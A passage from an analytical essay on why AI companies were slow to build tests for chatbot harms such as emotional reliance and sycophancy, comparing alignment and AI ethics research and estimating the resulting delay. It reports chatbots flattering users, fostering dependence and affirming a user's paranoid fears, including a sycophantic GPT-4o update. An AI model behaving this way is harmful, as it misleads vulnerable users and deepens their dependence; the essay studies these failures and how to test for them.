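Lack of data held back some researchers much more than others. Phang and colleagues name limited access to ethically obtained conversations as an obstacle to studying wellbeing. Researchers outside the companies faced this obstacle throughout. Those inside needed a way to analyse private conversations without reading them, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies used language models to do the reading. Anthropic's system, Clio, dates from 2024, and earlier models might not have been reliable enough. These obstacles explain part of the delay, regardless of how researchers classified the harms.

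The best evidence that somebody could have started sooner is the randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, which didn't need anybody's private conversations because they recruited volunteers and gave them a chatbot. Voice mode didn't exist yet in early 2023, but researchers could have run a text-only version then and published it before the end of that year. That version could have tested the central question of whether people become lonelier or more dependent over a month.

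Slow clinical evidence is the weakest of the four explanations, at least for tests of what chatbots write. Psychiatrists began publishing detailed cases only after chatbots had a mass audience, and Chalkidis and Søgaard note that addiction to AI was still not a formal diagnosis in 2026. OpenAI built its tests without waiting for a formal diagnosis. It wrote policies on how a chatbot should respond, consulted clinicians and graded the replies. Nobody needs to know how often chatbots cause psychosis to see that a model shouldn't tell a frightened user that his neighbours are spying on him. Clinical evidence matters more for deciding which failures are the most dangerous and how many should block a release.

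### Whether AI ethics was any quicker

AI ethics is a useful comparison because its researchers had no reason to treat these harms as outside their field. Weidinger and colleagues had listed them as risks in 2021. If the classification was the main cause of delay, ethics researchers should have produced tests for these harms well before alignment researchers did.

Psychological harms don't seem to have received much more attention at the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Chalkidis and Søgaard repeated their search there and found trends similar to those at the technical conferences, with most attention going to false or misleading information. They cite one 2025 paper from that conference that catalogued the psychological risks of chatbots from users' own experiences. Such a catalogue helps people decide what to test, but it isn't a test that engineers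 can run on a model.

Usable tests of anthropomorphism came at about the same time. Phang and colleagues compare their own classifiers with detectors of human-like behaviour that Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, including Weidinger, published in 2025. Weidinger had also worked on the list, but more than three years passed between it and the detectors. By then, alignment researchers had been testing models for sycophancy for over two years.

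This suggests that something held back both communities, probably the difficulty of measuring harms that develop slowly and the lack of users to study. But ethics researchers outside companies had less money and no access to the models' training, so their slow progress doesn't show that a well-funded alignment team at OpenAI would have been equally slow.

### Skills and authority

Alignment researchers had some of the necessary skills, such as building automated graders, finding out what a reward model favours and changing a model's training. At least one of them moved from studying models to studying people: Sharma led both the 2023 research on sycophancy and the 2026 study of Claude's users. Alignment researchers had less experience with long studies of people, but they could find partners who had it, as OpenAI did at MIT.

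Authority over releases was harder to get. The GPT-4o system card credits Phang and the three other OpenAI researchers who studied emotional use for their safety work. OpenAI promised in the card to investigate emotional reliance, and about seven months later, in March 2025, the four researchers reported that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. OpenAI knew more about emotional reliance than it ever had, but it still released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in late April.

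Even if a month is too short for research to change a company's procedures, a study in 2023 would probably not have changed them either unless somebody had the power to make its findings a condition for release. OpenAI's alignment team at the time worked on future systems and had no evident authority over ChatGPT's personality.

### How long a delay the evidence supports

Sycophancy gives a rough idea of what might have happened without the classification. Sycophancy and emotional reliance arose in the same products under similar commercial pressure, but alignment researchers treated sycophancy as part of their field and left emotional reliance mostly to others.

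Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in language models in December 2022. The first large studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT came in March 2025. OpenAI promised a release test for sycophancy in May 2025 and reported one for emotional reliance that October. If emotional reliance would otherwise have been studied and tested for as early as sycophancy was, the classification delayed research by about two years and release tests by about six months.

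Both figures are probably too high. Sycophancy is easier to measure, because a single reply can reveal it, so research on it would have started earlier in any case. A public embarrassment also led OpenAI to test for sycophancy, and without it the company might have added both tests at the same time. But earlier studies of users might have given staff a stronger argument for testing for both harms before April 2025, in which case six months would be too low.

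Researchers had described these harms before ChatGPT was released, and OpenAI then went almost three years without a standard test for emotional reliance. Given the quick improvement in late 2025, an earlier test would probably have reduced bad replies. The classification may have been one reason nobody built that test earlier, but this is much less certain. Nothing in the record shows that it was the main reason, and the fact that work in AI ethics moved at a similar pace is evidence against that.

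Internal records could largely settle whether the classification delayed work on harm to users. The critics would have a strong case if OpenAI's staff proposed a test for emotional reliance in 2023 and managers replied that it belonged to another team, but not if managers replied that it would reduce engagement or that nobody knew how to measure dependence. Lawsuits may reveal such documents, because plaintiffs can demand them.

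OpenAI and Anthropic organised their safety work differently, so researchers could also compare when each company first proposed, built and enforced a test for the same harm. Anthropic's alignment team has reportedly included a specialist in users' distress since January 2026. If Anthropic now catches new kinds of harm to users sooner than companies of similar size that keep this work separate from alignment, that would be evidence that the separation causes delay.
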